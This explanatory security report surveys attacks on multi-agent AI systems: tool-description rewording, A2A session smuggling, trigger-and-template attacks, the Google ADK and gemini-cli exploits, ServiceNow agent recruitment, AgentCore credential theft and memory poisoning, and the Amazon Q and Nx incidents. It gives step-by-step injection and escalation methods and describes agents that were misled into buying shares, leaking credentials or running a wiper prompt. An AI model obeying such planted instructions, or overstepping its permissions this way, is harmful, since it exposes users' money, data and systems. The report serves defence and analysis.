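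Dai and colleagues' own attack, TSA, starts with a genuine tool's description and rewords it repeatedly. After each change, it checks which tool a test model chooses and how natural the wording is. TSA succeeded 92% and 90% of the time on the same two benchmarks. On the first benchmark, none of five detectors flagged more than 4.25% of its descriptions. People who ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least (6) gave TSA's an average rank of 4.00 and the genuine ones 4.03. Asking users to read descriptions before approving them is therefore weak protection against this attack.

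Anbiaee and colleagues tested which features of a tool lead a model to choose it. They gave five models a genuine tool for fetching and storing data, along with an attacker's tool, and varied the attacker's name, description and inputs. The table gives the share of 50 trials in which each model chose the attacker's tool, followed by the share in which it asked the user what to do, if any:

| Attacker's tool | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
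|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same name and description, suitable inputs** | 6%, asked 94% | 84%, asked 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Same name and description, unsuitable inputs** | 0%, asked 22% | 0%, asked 46% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Same name, unrelated description, suitable inputs** | 0%, asked 22% | 60%, asked 22% | 28% | 12% | 40% |
| **Unrelated name, description claiming official approval, suitable inputs** | 0%, asked 22% | 42%, asked 56% | 50% | 4% | 20% |

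The inputs a tool accepted had the largest effect on whether it was chosen. An attacker's tool with the right name and description was never chosen if it couldn't accept the data the task required. The 100% rates need careful interpretation because the two tools had the same name and description. A model choosing at random would have picked the attacker's tool about half the time, so something else probably determined the choice, such as the order of the tools or how the application handled duplicate names.

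Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user instead of guessing. This helps only if the user can tell which tool is genuine, so the application also needs to show each tool's verified supplier. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend tying each tool to a verified supplier, which would let software reject the wrong tool without relying on the model's judgement.

All these success rates assume that the attacker's tool is already available to the agent. If the purchasing company's developers give the payment agent a single transfer tool, the agent never sees a rival's description. The attack is more plausible when agents can search a public directory. Dai and colleagues name several MCP directories that accept tools from anyone. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites a survey of six marketplaces in which more than half of the listed projects were invalid or of little value.

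### A remote agent that asks for more

A company can also hand part of a task to another organisation's agent. The supplier of that agent can make it lie in its answers, like a malicious agent that reports to a manager, but can also make it ask questions and make requests of its own. In October 2025, Unit 42 described a way to exploit this, called agent session smuggling.

The attack uses A2A, a communication protocol that lets two agents exchange several messages about the same task and remember what they have said. One agent sends a normal request to a malicious remote agent. Before answering, the remote agent sends extra messages containing questions or instructions, and adapts them to the replies. It then gives the expected answer. The user normally sees only this answer and has no reason to suspect that anything else happened.

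Unit 42 built a financial assistant that could see a user's investments and buy shares, and a malicious research assistant that supplied market news. In the first demonstration, the user asked for news about AI companies. The research assistant asked the financial assistant apparently harmless questions and gradually obtained the user's chat history, the financial assistant's instructions and a description of its tools. In the second, the research assistant presented extra steps as part of processing the request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares without the user's knowledge.

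Unit 42 argues that MCP servers can't do this as easily because they usually handle each call separately and don't run on language models. But a tool's supplier could put a language model behind the tool and tailor each result to the previous one, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. A2A does make a long exchange look normal. Unit 42 found no fault in the protocol and had not seen anyone use the attack outside its tests. It didn't report how often the attack succeeded, and the second demonstration relied on the attacker already knowing which tools the financial assistant had.

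Unit 42 mainly recommends having ordinary software pause any sensitive action and ask the user to confirm it through a channel the model can't influence. This would probably have stopped the purchase, but not the first attack, unless the software also treated answering another agent's questions as sensitive. In the purchasing system, for example, a supplier's agent could ask what other firms charge before it confirms an order, and learn the company's prices without interacting with the payment agent.

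Unit 42 also recommends comparing each incoming message with the user's original request and ending the exchange if the topic changes. If the user asked for news, an order to buy shares is clearly off topic. A question about which shares the user owns is harder to reject, because a research assistant might need the answer to choose relevant stories. Limiting what the financial assistant can reveal would be safer than judging each question, since a request for general news needs no access to the user's chat history. Unit 42 recommends signed Agent Cards as well, but acknowledges that they don't help if a correctly identified agent turns malicious.

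### Fragments that are harmful only together

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies an attack designed to pass the tests a company might run on a remote agent before using it. The attacker hides a template, which is standing text, in one remote agent's prompt and puts a short trigger phrase in the user's query. Each is meant to be harmless without the other.

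The attack also requires the part of the query with the trigger to reach the remote agent with the template. A client agent, which acts as the manager, splits the query into parts and sends each part to a remote agent. For example, a traveller's request for a flight, a hotel and the balance of a rewards account might be split among three agents.

Arif and colleagues used a simulated router. Only parts of the query that concern an account can reach the compromised agent. Without the trigger, they reach it with probability α. With the trigger, the probability is

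min(1, α + ρ),

where ρ is how strongly the trigger influences the router. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.2, ρ is 0.4, and the template works 80% of the time once the trigger arrives. The attack then succeeds with probability (0.2 + 0.4) × 0.8 = 0.48. If the trigger had no influence on the router, this would fall to 0.16.

With GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded 22% of the time at ρ = 0, 51% at ρ = 0.4 and 73% at ρ = 0.8. The trigger or the template alone produced the harmful response at most 5% of the time. The difference between using both and using only one was less clear with smaller models. In one setting with Mistral 7B, the template alone produced the response half the time, so a company that tested that agent would have had a good chance of noticing.

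The higher rates depend on treating ρ as something the attacker can choose, even though Arif and colleagues say that the attacker can't change the router. A real attacker would have to find a phrase that happened to affect routing. The experiments counted an attack as successful when the compromised agent printed a fixed marker, which shows that the pieces combined but not that they could cause a particular harm.

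The attacker needs access in two places, which makes the attack less plausible than supplying a malicious agent alone. A dishonest customer who had also tampered with one of a firm's agents would have access in both. An outsider might get someone else to type the trigger, for example by printing it on an invoice as a reference number that a clerk copies into a request. An attacker who runs the remote agent could also attack without a trigger, so the main advantage of a trigger is that the agent behaves normally until the attacker wants it to act.

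Filters that check one message at a time did much worse once Arif and colleagues had optimised the attack, because neither fragment of it looks malicious. Limiting the agents to approved tools reduced the attack's success rate with GPT-5-mini from 73% to 62%, and giving each agent only its own part of the query reduced it to 58%. These figures may understate the value of limiting tools, because an agent can print a marker without a tool but can't make a payment without access to the bank.

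A company could also assign account requests to agents by fixed rules that ignore the rest of the wording. The trigger would then no longer affect routing, but the attack would still work whenever the rules sent the request to the compromised agent.

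## The Google ADK repository, where one agent could call a more powerful one

In August 2026, Pillar Security reported that Google had given a trusted contributor's account to an agent that anyone could write to. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two ways an outsider could have used this agent to start a more powerful one, both of which only required posting text. The two agents were connected because one could post comments and the other started in response to comments, though nobody had designed them to work together.

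The agents worked on adk-python, the public GitHub repository for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). Trail of Bits had reproduced control-flow hijacking in ADK a year earlier. Anyone can open an issue to report a problem or a pull request to propose a code change. A maintainer decides whether to merge the change. GitHub also runs workflows, which are automated jobs that start after events such as a new comment. Each workflow runs on a temporary computer called a runner and uses a token, a digital key that permits certain actions.

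### How a comment could start the restricted agent

The public agent sorted new pull requests and could read, label and comment on them. The restricted agent, which ran on Google's Gemini model, was for maintainers. It started when a trusted user posted a comment beginning with a set phrase, and it treated the rest of the comment as its instructions. The workflow checked only which account had posted the comment.

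Google had given the public agent a user account, adk-bot, with collaborator status, which projects normally reserve for people they know. If an outsider could get the public agent to post the set phrase, the comment would pass the check.

Lisichkin tested this in a copy of the setup, with one of his own accounts in place of adk-bot. At first the public agent ignored his planted instruction, because its system prompt told it to follow the project's rules for contributors. Those rules were public, so he rewrote the instruction to make posting the comment look like a step they required. The agent then posted the comment, and the restricted agent started. He doesn't give a success rate.

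Another researcher had already shown that the public agent on the live repository could be made to repeat an outsider's text, by getting it to post a marker the researcher had chosen. Lisichkin showed that such a comment could start the restricted agent, but only in his copy.

### A false record of a review

Google had connected the restricted agent to a limited set of GitHub tools. But the agent's settings had no list of permitted tools, so it could also run any command on the runner, including one that read the workflow's token. The token couldn't change the code, but it could edit other people's comments, change labels, and submit or dismiss reviews.

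Lisichkin at first thought this too weak to be interesting, as he recalls in Strike Graph's *AI Agent Hacks Another AI Agent Inside Google* (2026), an interview. He then worked out how an attacker could use it to mislead a maintainer:

1. The attacker makes some genuine contributions to gain the maintainers' trust.
2. The attacker opens pull request A, which mixes a real fix with malicious code, and waits for a collaborator to ask a maintainer to review it.
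3. The attacker opens pull request B, which contains the planted text. The public agent reads it and posts the comment that starts the restricted agent.
4. Using the restricted agent's token, the attack changes the collaborator's comment on A, so that the collaborator seems to approve of the code and to have asked for an automated check.
5. The attack posts a favourable review from GitHub's own bot account, removes the request for a human review and labels A as approved.

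A maintainer who then opened A would read that a colleague had liked the change and an automated reviewer had found no faults. Lisichkin produced this false record in his copy, using his own accounts for the collaborator and the maintainer. A real maintainer would still have had to merge A by hand, and Lisichkin didn't test whether one would.

A list of permitted tools could have prevented the false review even after the restricted agent had started. The GitHub tools it was supposed to use couldn't submit or dismiss reviews, so the attack depended on running a command to get the token.

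### Stealing the bot's credentials

Soon after Lisichkin's discovery, Google added two more workflows to the repository, both using an agent built with its Antigravity software. One analysed issues and pull requests from outsiders. The other wrote code to fix an issue, but only after a trusted user posted a command. The analysing agent also posted as adk-bot, which counted as a trusted user, so an attacker could plant text in an issue to get the agent to post the command and start the other workflow.

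The Antigravity agent's only protection was a check that limited it to commands for Git and GitHub's command-line program. Git can start other programs, and the check didn't cover files the agent wrote, so an attacker could still run any code. The runner held adk-bot's long-lived token, a Google API key, and a key to a Google Cloud service account, which is an account for software. Lisichkin recorded a video in which text planted in an issue led to the theft of the bot's token, but he doesn't say whether this happened in Google's repository or a copy.

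The attacker may not have needed the second workflow, because the analysing workflow ran the same agent and also had the bot's token and the cloud credentials on its runner. If so, a better barrier between the workflows would not have protected the credentials, and Google would have had to keep them away from any agent that reads outsiders' text.

It is unclear how much damage the stolen credentials could have done. The workflow declared permission to change the repository's code, but only for a temporary token it didn't use. Outsiders couldn't see what adk-bot's own token allowed, and Lisichkin doesn't claim that this token could change the main version of the code. Google told him that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for building and running AI models, in a project used only for managing GitHub. It also said that code from the repository went through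 a further internal import and review.

### Why Google paid no bounty

Google accepted both of Lisichkin's reports in June 2026. By 2 July it had removed the workflows that exposed the credentials, although adk-bot's token still had broad permissions. It confirmed a fix on 21 July. Google also made the repository more secure against the false-review attack and credited Lisichkin for that report, but paid no bounty for it. Google said this was because a maintainer still had to merge the malicious change, and it doesn't reward reports in which compromising the software requires social engineering (deceiving a person). It had not yet decided on a reward for the other report when Pillar published its findings.

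Google was right that the attacker couldn't merge anything. Lisichkin agrees, and credits human review and Google's other safeguards with keeping the repository safe. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, is therefore misleading when it treats the harm as having happened.

Google's reason is less convincing as a judgement of how much the flaw mattered. The attacker could write "this code is safe" under a trusted collaborator's name, where it would be harder to doubt than under their own. A maintainer who reread all the code would be just as likely to find the malicious part, but one who relied on a colleague's review would have less reason to look. The attack would have made the human check less reliable, though nobody has measured by how much.

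### The gemini-cli finding

Four months earlier, in April 2026, Lisichkin had reported a flaw in how Google used Gemini CLI, its open-source coding agent. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes an agent that labelled new issues in several Google repositories and ran in a mode that approved every tool call automatically. In the live google/draco repository, another Google project, text in an issue caused the agent to publish credentials from its runner. Lisichkin immediately deleted them from the page and told Google, which fixed the problem within a day.

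The repository for Gemini CLI itself was a more valuable target, because an attacker who could change its code could reach everyone who installed the program. Google had kept the workflow's token out of the agent's environment, but an earlier step had saved a copy on disk, where the agent could read it. An attacker couldn't use this token to change the code, but could use it to start other workflows. One of them had permission to change the code and would run a version chosen by whoever started it. An attacker could use that workflow to run malicious code, steal its stronger token and then alter Gemini CLI.

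This attack involved only one agent, because the second workflow was ordinary software. But as with the ADK repository, the attacker used a program with few permissions to start one with more permissions.

On 24 April, Google released a fix for the flaw Lisichkin found, which made the automatic mode respect the list of permitted tools. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives the problem the maximum severity of 10, but that score also covers a separate flaw that Elad Meged of Novee Security discovered, in which Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folders it worked in.

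Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, published in August, shows that this fix was incomplete. The updated program looked for the list under a new name, but Google's workflows still used the old one, so the program ignored the list and allowed every tool. An attacker could again plant text to run any command and, through an account with excessive permissions, gain control over much of a Google Cloud project. Google fixed the flaws and described the project as a sandbox for sorting issues. Google's developers could have caught the mistake by asking the agent to run a forbidden command and checking that the software blocked it.

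### What a test with a relaxed system prompt can show

Lisichkin demonstrated the full gemini-cli attack in a copy of the two workflows. His only change was to relax the system prompt so that the agent would follow the planted text. He says he wanted to test what an attacker could do after a successful injection, not whether the injection would succeed. The August test took the same approach.

The probability that the whole attack succeeds is

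P(agent obeys) × P(the rest works, given that the agent has obeyed).

Relaxing the prompt makes the agent almost certain to obey the attacker, so the test measures what can happen once it does. In the gemini-cli attack, the agent only had to run one command that sent the token to the attacker. Everything after that depended on GitHub's permissions, and the prompt's wording couldn't change those. The test is therefore good evidence that the permissions were dangerous. It is also a demanding check on any fix, because a repaired system should stop the attack even when the agent obeys.

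The test can't measure the attack's success rate on the real system or how much protection the original prompt gave. The live test on google/draco is some evidence that the original prompt wouldn't have been enough, since that repository used the same workflow template. Lisichkin reports that the model had refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name but obeyed his text, which didn't mention secrets. However, publishing credentials in an issue is a different action from sending a token to an unknown server.

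Pillar Security argues that the first factor matters little, because a determined attacker could copy the public workflow and refine their text in private until it worked. Repeated attempts on the live system would also help the attacker, but dozens of strange issues on a public page might attract attention. A prompt that makes an agent harder to mislead therefore still has some value, but it doesn't justify giving the agent permissions that would be disastrous if it obeyed an attacker.

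### Whether this was the first real case

Lisichkin calls the ADK finding the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. *I'll just call you*, Lisichkin's summary of a poster for the DEF CON security conference, more cautiously calls it "one of the first documented" paths of this kind.

A possible earlier case involves ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage support tickets and other records. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that an attacker could get one of ServiceNow's Now Assist agents to recruit others. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni had found that agents published to the same channel joined the same team by default and could find each other. When an agent couldn't finish a task alone, an orchestrator looked for a teammate that could help.

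Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One sorted tickets, and the other could read and change records. He created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he put an instruction in a ticket telling the agent to copy another ticket's contents into it. When the administrator asked the sorting agent to handle the ticket, it called the more powerful one, which copied the contents to where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make an ordinary user an administrator and to email data to an outsider.

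ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation.

| | Shown on a live system | Shown in a test setup | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ADK, false review** | The public agent posts an outsider's text | The comment starts the restricted agent, and the stolen token creates a false review | A maintainer merges the malicious change |
| **gemini-cli** | An agent on google/draco publishes credentials | With a relaxed prompt, the attacker gains control of the code | The agent obeys under its original prompt |
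| **ServiceNow** | – | One agent recruits another, which copies a private ticket | The attack works on a customer's system |

Pillar's claim holds only in a narrow sense. AppOmni had already shown one agent calling a more powerful one in a commercial product, but Costello had chosen and deployed those agents himself, whereas Pillar found the weakness in agents that Google had deployed for its own work. Nobody used one agent to exploit another on a live system in either case, so "exploitation in production" overstates the ADK finding. Both companies also had a commercial reason to stress the danger. Pillar sells protection for agents in software development, and AppOmni (2025) launched a product against attacks on ServiceNow agents in the same month as the news report.

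Anyone with a GitHub account could write to the ADK agent, while the ServiceNow attacker needed an account that could create tickets in the target company's system, such as an employee's account.

### The confused-deputy problem

Like control-flow hijacking, Costello's and Lisichkin's attacks turn an agent into a confused deputy. The term comes from a 1988 example by the computer scientist Norm Hardy. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write to the folder that held a company's billing records. A user asked it to save output under the name of the billing file, and it overwrote the records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, and the compiler could not separate its own permissions from the user's.

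In the ADK repository, an outsider gained the use of a collaborator's status through the public agent, and then the use of the restricted agent's token through that agent. Each check correctly identified the account that had made the request, but the outsider was behind the request.

By default, the ServiceNow agents ran with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator, even while following instructions written by the ticket's author.

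### Separate identities for agents

According to *Агент против агента*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), Pillar's researchers think a separate bot account for the public agent could have prevented most of the false-review attack. If that account had lacked collaborator status, the agent could still have commented on pull requests, but its comments would have failed the restricted workflow's check. The protection would end if someone added the account to the list of trusted users, which a maintainer might do so that the public agent could request reviews automatically.

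A separate identity also makes it easier to limit an agent's permissions and trace what it did. Two weeks after Pillar's report, Saboo and Dong (2026) of Google recommended in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* that each agent have its own service account and a key for signing every change to a database. The signature would reveal that an intruder had altered a refund after the agent approved it, but not that a customer had talked the agent into approving it. So they also recommended having ordinary software enforce limits, such as rejecting a refund larger than the order.

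Separate accounts wouldn't have stopped the ServiceNow attack if the powerful agent had still accepted every request from its teammate. AppOmni recommends putting agents with different duties in different teams, so that a harmless agent can't recruit a powerful one. It also recommends having a person approve each action by tools that change records or send email.

### Checking who caused a request

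To stop a confused deputy, software can check who caused a request as well as who posted it, and allow the request only if both have permission. In the ADK repository, an outsider's pull request started the public agent, so the software would treat the outsider as a cause of the agent's comment. The comment would fail the check even if a collaborator's account posted it.

Such a check must define "cause" broadly. In the ServiceNow test, the administrator started the task, but the attacker who wrote the ticket supplied the harmful instruction. Because software can't reliably tell which text influenced a model's decision, the safe rule is to count everyone whose text the agent has read. Under that rule, agents handling the attacker's ticket could have done only what both the administrator and the attacker were allowed to do, so they couldn't have copied the private ticket, which the attacker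 had no right to read.

The software must keep this record itself and send it with each request. If the receiving agent had to ask the sending agent who originally made a request, planted text could cause the sending agent to give a false answer.

The safe rule would also block useful work. An agent that compares a new ticket with older ones has to read tickets that the new ticket's author can't see. In the purchasing system, the rule would block every payment, because each one begins with an invoice from a supplier, who has no right to move the company's money. A person could approve the exceptions, but in his interview with Strike Graph, Lisichkin argues against requiring human approval for everything, partly because reviewers get tired. The company could instead let its software approve a payment when the amount matches an employee's order and the account number matches the supplier's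 record, and send only the remaining payments to a person.

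## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, where one agent's credentials reached the others

In October 2026, the security company Zenity reported that a stranger who could chat with one public agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore could gain access to every other agent that the same customer ran on the service in that region. The service's default settings included broad permissions that connected the agents, even if they never exchanged messages.

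### How a cloud agent gets its permissions

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs customers' agents. It puts each session in its own microVM, a small virtual machine that behaves like a separate computer. The agent often needs other AWS services, for example to save a conversation or read a file, so its owner gives it an execution role, a set of permissions. AgentCore creates temporary credentials for this role, and a metadata service inside the microVM provides them to the agent's software on request.

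Anyone who obtains the credentials can use them from another computer until they expire hours later. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor inside the virtual machine can obtain them. The metadata service can't distinguish a request the agent needs for its work from one an attacker has prompted the agent to make.

Each permission names an action and the resources it applies to. If the company in the purchasing example ran its agents on AgentCore, it could allow the reader to use only the reader's own memory. A wildcard (an asterisk) in place of the memory's name would extend the permission to every agent's memory in the company's account. The "complete session isolation" that AWS advertises separates the machines the agents run on, so it wouldn't stop the reader from using valid credentials to open the payment agent's memory.

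### Roles that covered the whole account

In April 2026, Unit 42, which had earlier tested Amazon's supervisor agents, published a study of the AgentCore starter toolkit. The toolkit is a program that sets up an agent together with its memory and execution role. Unit 42 found wildcards throughout the roles it created. An attacker who had already taken control of one agent could use its role to reach four kinds of resources:

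- **Code images:** the attacker could download the packaged software of any agent in the account, and of unrelated programs too.
- **Memories:** the attacker could read or change any agent's memory, given the memory's identifier.
- **Code interpreters:** the attacker could run programs in any of the account's code interpreters, which are sandboxes for code that agents write. Each interpreter can have its own role, possibly with more permissions than the agent's.
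- **Other agents:** the attacker could send requests to any agent, including internal ones.

The main obstacle to reading another agent's memory was getting the identifier. Unit 42 downloaded an agent's code image and found the identifier in one of its files.

The last item on the list would be the most dangerous in the purchasing system. With narrow permissions, an intruder who controls the reader has to get a false account number past the manager. With the toolkit's role, the intruder could skip the manager and ask the payment agent directly for a transfer, even though the reader itself still couldn't call the bank's transfer function.

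Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, describes an automated version of the attack built by the security company Mitigant. It places an attacking agent and a victim agent in one account and tries all four routes. The attack itself takes less than a minute. A single request returned the victim's conversation history, which included passwords for other software and customers' identity data. Mitigant had set up the victim agent, so the test shows how much one request can return but not what companies' agents actually store. Torkura also notes that an attacker gains nothing from using an interpreter unless that interpreter has a more powerful role.

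### From a chat message to the credentials

Unit 42's attacker starts with control of an agent. Zenity showed how a member of the public might get the same permissions without it. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, explains that the researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests, then attacked it through its chat:

1. The attacker asks the agent to fetch its own temporary credentials and send them to the attacker's server.
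2. The attacker uses the credentials on another computer and no longer needs the agent.
3. The role allows the attacker to list all the AgentCore agents in the same account and region (the group of data centres where they run), along with the identifiers of their memories.
4. The attacker downloads the agents' code, reads their users' private conversations and calls internal agents.
5. The attacker collects the keys that the agents use to log in to other services.
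6. The attacker writes instructions into the agents' memories.

The attacker has to mislead a model only in the first step. After that, the attacker can read conversations or collect keys by sending requests to Amazon's ordinary software, which checks that the credentials are valid. The other agents' safety training and prompt filters can't prevent this because the requests never reach those agents' models.

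If an agent logs in to a system outside the account, such as a customer database run by another firm, the attacker may be able to use its key there too. The account and region therefore limit which agents the attacker can reach, but not the total damage.

The attack requires a public agent that can make web requests or run commands and that follows the attacker's instructions. Its owner must also have given it the default role or a similarly broad one. Zenity attacked an agent it had built for the purpose, so it is unclear how often a company's chatbot would reveal its credentials. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no known use of the attack by criminals.

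### Amazon's response

AWS doesn't consider this a vulnerability. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) reports that AWS calls access to the role's credentials documented and expected, and says that reaching another account requires explicit authorisation. AWS advises customers to follow least privilege and to give an agent's role no more permissions than the agent's users have. It had already told Unit 42 that the toolkit's automatic roles "should never be used in a production system".

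Since 14 February 2026, AWS has nevertheless required software on newly deployed agents to obtain a token from the metadata service before asking for credentials. Getting the token takes a different type of web request, which, as Spcnet.it explains, makes the theft much harder for an attacker who can only get an agent to fetch pages.

The token doesn't stop an attacker who can run code inside the microVM, because the code can make both requests. BeyondTrust, a security company, obtained credentials this way from machines that required the token. The attack used an AWS permission to run commands directly in the microVM, so the model never saw them. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports separate flaws in AgentCore's software kit that could let attackers run commands in its sandboxes and reach credentials. Blocking one of these routes may leave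 another open, but a narrow role limits the damage from all of them.

AWS also narrowed the default role. Zenity had reported the problem on 12 January and found the permissions unchanged on 22 June. Cornelißen reports that by 29 September, the role no longer allowed an agent to call other agents, read their private conversations or retrieve stored keys. It is unclear whether the change also applied to roles that customers had already created. If it didn't, agents using those roles remain exposed until their owners edit the roles.

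After Unit 42's report, AWS added a warning to the toolkit's documentation that the automatic roles are for development and testing. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* now recommends a newer program for setting up agents, the AgentCore CLI. AWS gives the same warning about the permissions the CLI creates.

AWS is right that a customer who wrote a narrow role would have contained the attack. But customers get a default role automatically, and a warning helps only those who read it. AWS could also have narrowed the role much sooner, since the restrictions it eventually added didn't require customers to rewrite their agents' prompts or replace their models.

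There seem to be no public figures on how many companies used the default roles for live agents. Sonrai Security's *AWS Bedrock Agent Permissions* says that companies almost never remove permissions they added during development. This is plausible, but Sonrai sells tools for managing permissions and gives no numbers.

### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means storing false information or malicious instructions in an agent's memory to influence what it does later. In AgentCore, the attacker adds an entry to the record of a conversation. Software that turns conversations into long-term memories may then store the entry's content, and the agent can retrieve it in later sessions.

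Zenity's researchers stored an instruction in other agents' memories to read a particular web page before every reply and follow any instructions there. An attacker who controlled that page could change the agents' orders at any time without touching their memories again. The stolen credentials would expire within hours, but the stored instruction would remain until someone deleted it, even if the role was narrowed afterwards.

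The company would also struggle to find the instruction in its logs. Torkura found that AWS's activity log doesn't record writes to agents' memories by default. When Mitigant turned on additional logging, the log recorded the write but hid its text. A company that suspects poisoning therefore has to inspect the memories themselves.

An attacker without permission to write to an agent's memory can try to get the agent to write to it. In an earlier demonstration on AgentCore, Zenity used a malicious tool whose reply caused an agent to save an instruction to encrypt the sales records it handled. This attacker had to supply a tool, but a user who can only talk to an agent can sometimes poison its memory too.

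Dong, Xu and colleagues described such an attack, MINJA, in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025). It works on agents that save past questions with their own reasoning and use similar records as examples when answering new questions. The attacker and the victim must share a memory.

Suppose the manager in the purchasing system answers employees' questions in this way, and a dishonest employee wants it to confuse supplier A with supplier B. The employee asks about A's account and adds a hint that A's details are now in B's file. The manager follows the hint in its reasoning and saves the exchange. The employee then repeats the question with shorter and shorter hints, until the saved question looks like one a colleague might ask. When a colleague asks about A, the manager finds the saved reasoning and gives B's account number.

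MINJA got its records into memory in more than 95% of attempts and produced the intended wrong result in about 70%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) retested it on agents that answer questions about health records, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The attack was far less effective when the memory already held genuine records, probably because an agent retrieves only a few records for each question and the malicious ones compete with genuine ones on the same subject.

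An attacker with write permission has a large advantage because they don't have to persuade the agent to save anything, and they can write to the memories of agents that outsiders can't talk to. The default role that Zenity examined also allowed an attacker to delete entries from conversations, which could remove some of the entries competing with the malicious one. The agent must still retrieve the malicious entry and act on it. Torkura doesn't report how often that happened, so the attack's success rate can't be compared with MINJA's 70%.

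### How the attacker's access grew

A threat model that described Zenity's attacker only by their starting position would say that they can send messages to one agent and read the replies. This is true at the beginning, but each successful step gives the attacker new access:

| What the attacker has | What it allows | What could prevent the next step |
|---|---|---|
| **A chat with one agent** | Sending requests and reading replies | Giving the agent no tool that can reach its credentials |
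| **The agent's credentials** | Using its role from any computer | Limiting the role to that agent's own resources |
| **Access to the other agents** | Reading conversations, calling agents and changing memories | Keeping login keys out of the role's reach |
| **Keys to other services** | Acting in those services as the agents | Limiting what each key permits |

The first step may be unlikely to succeed on any one attempt, but the attacker can keep trying in new conversations. A narrow role wouldn't prevent these attempts, but it would limit a successful attacker to one agent's permissions instead of every agent's.

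A company can estimate how far an attack might spread by assuming that one agent obeys the attacker completely. It lists everything that agent's credentials cover, then adds whatever the attacker could reach from there, and repeats this until the list stops growing. Some steps require the attacker to mislead another agent, but others need only valid credentials. With account-wide roles, for example, an attacker who controls the reader agent could read every agent's memory without misleading another agent.

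Account-wide roles also weaken defences that depend on most agents being honest. If the company compared answers from six readers, it could tolerate two malicious ones. But an intruder who took control of one reader could use its role to poison the memories of the other five, so all six might soon be compromised.

One remedy is to run the payment agent in a separate AWS account. An intruder with the reader's credentials then couldn't reach it unless the company had explicitly allowed access between the accounts. If the manager needs to call the payment agent, the company can allow only the manager's role to do so, and the intruder would again have to go through the manager.

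Giving each agent its own role helps only if the agents also run on separate machines. AWS warns that in a version of AgentCore that runs on machines in the customer's own account, any agent can read the credentials of every other agent on its machine. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, dated 2 December 2026, reports that AWS previewed separate identities for agents at its Las Vegas conference. Separate identities won't contain an attack if each has permissions for the whole account.

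## The access used in recorded attacks

Researchers discovered the AgentCore and ADK attacks, and no criminal is known to have used either. Most of the attacks that outsiders carried out on AI agents in 2025 and 2026 began with something anyone could do, such as proposing a code change, reporting a problem or publishing an add-on. In three well-documented cases, the attacker then obtained a credential and used it to put altered software into an official release.

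### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is an extension that adds Amazon's coding agent to a code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that a person who claimed responsibility for an attack on the extension said they had proposed a change to its public code and been given "admin credentials on a silver platter". AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms part of this account, reporting that a GitHub token with too many permissions allowed the attacker to add code, which the next release automatically included.

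JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the added code was meant to start the agent on the user's computer and tell it to wipe the machine and the user's cloud resources. AWS says a syntax error stopped the code from running. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, though not all of those users would have received this version.

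### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about six million installations a week. Strumpflohner (2025), in *S1ngularity*, describes how an attacker came to publish malicious versions of it:

1. The attacker opened a pull request with commands in its title. A workflow that checked titles ran the commands by mistake.
2. The commands stole a token that could change the project's code.
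3. The attacker used this token to run Nx's publishing workflow with a malicious script, which stole the key for publishing on npm.
4. The attacker published altered packages, which stayed available for four hours.

The workflow was ordinary software, so the attacker broke in without misleading an AI agent. The attack used agents only after a victim had installed an altered package. The package searched the victim's computer for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, started them with their permission checks switched off, and prompted them to list files that might contain secrets.

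Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the attack published secrets from more than 1,700 users on GitHub, and that Wiz or others verified over 2,000 of those secrets. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public.

The agents contributed little to the theft. About half of the victims had a coding agent installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could open blocked almost a quarter of its runs. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder. The agents helped steal files in fewer than a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 stolen files contained fewer than 100 different working secrets. The package's ordinary code took most of the rest directly. In *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, Wiz concludes that the attackers in this and similar incidents don't seem to have used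 AI for anything they couldn't have done without it.

### Cline, February 2026

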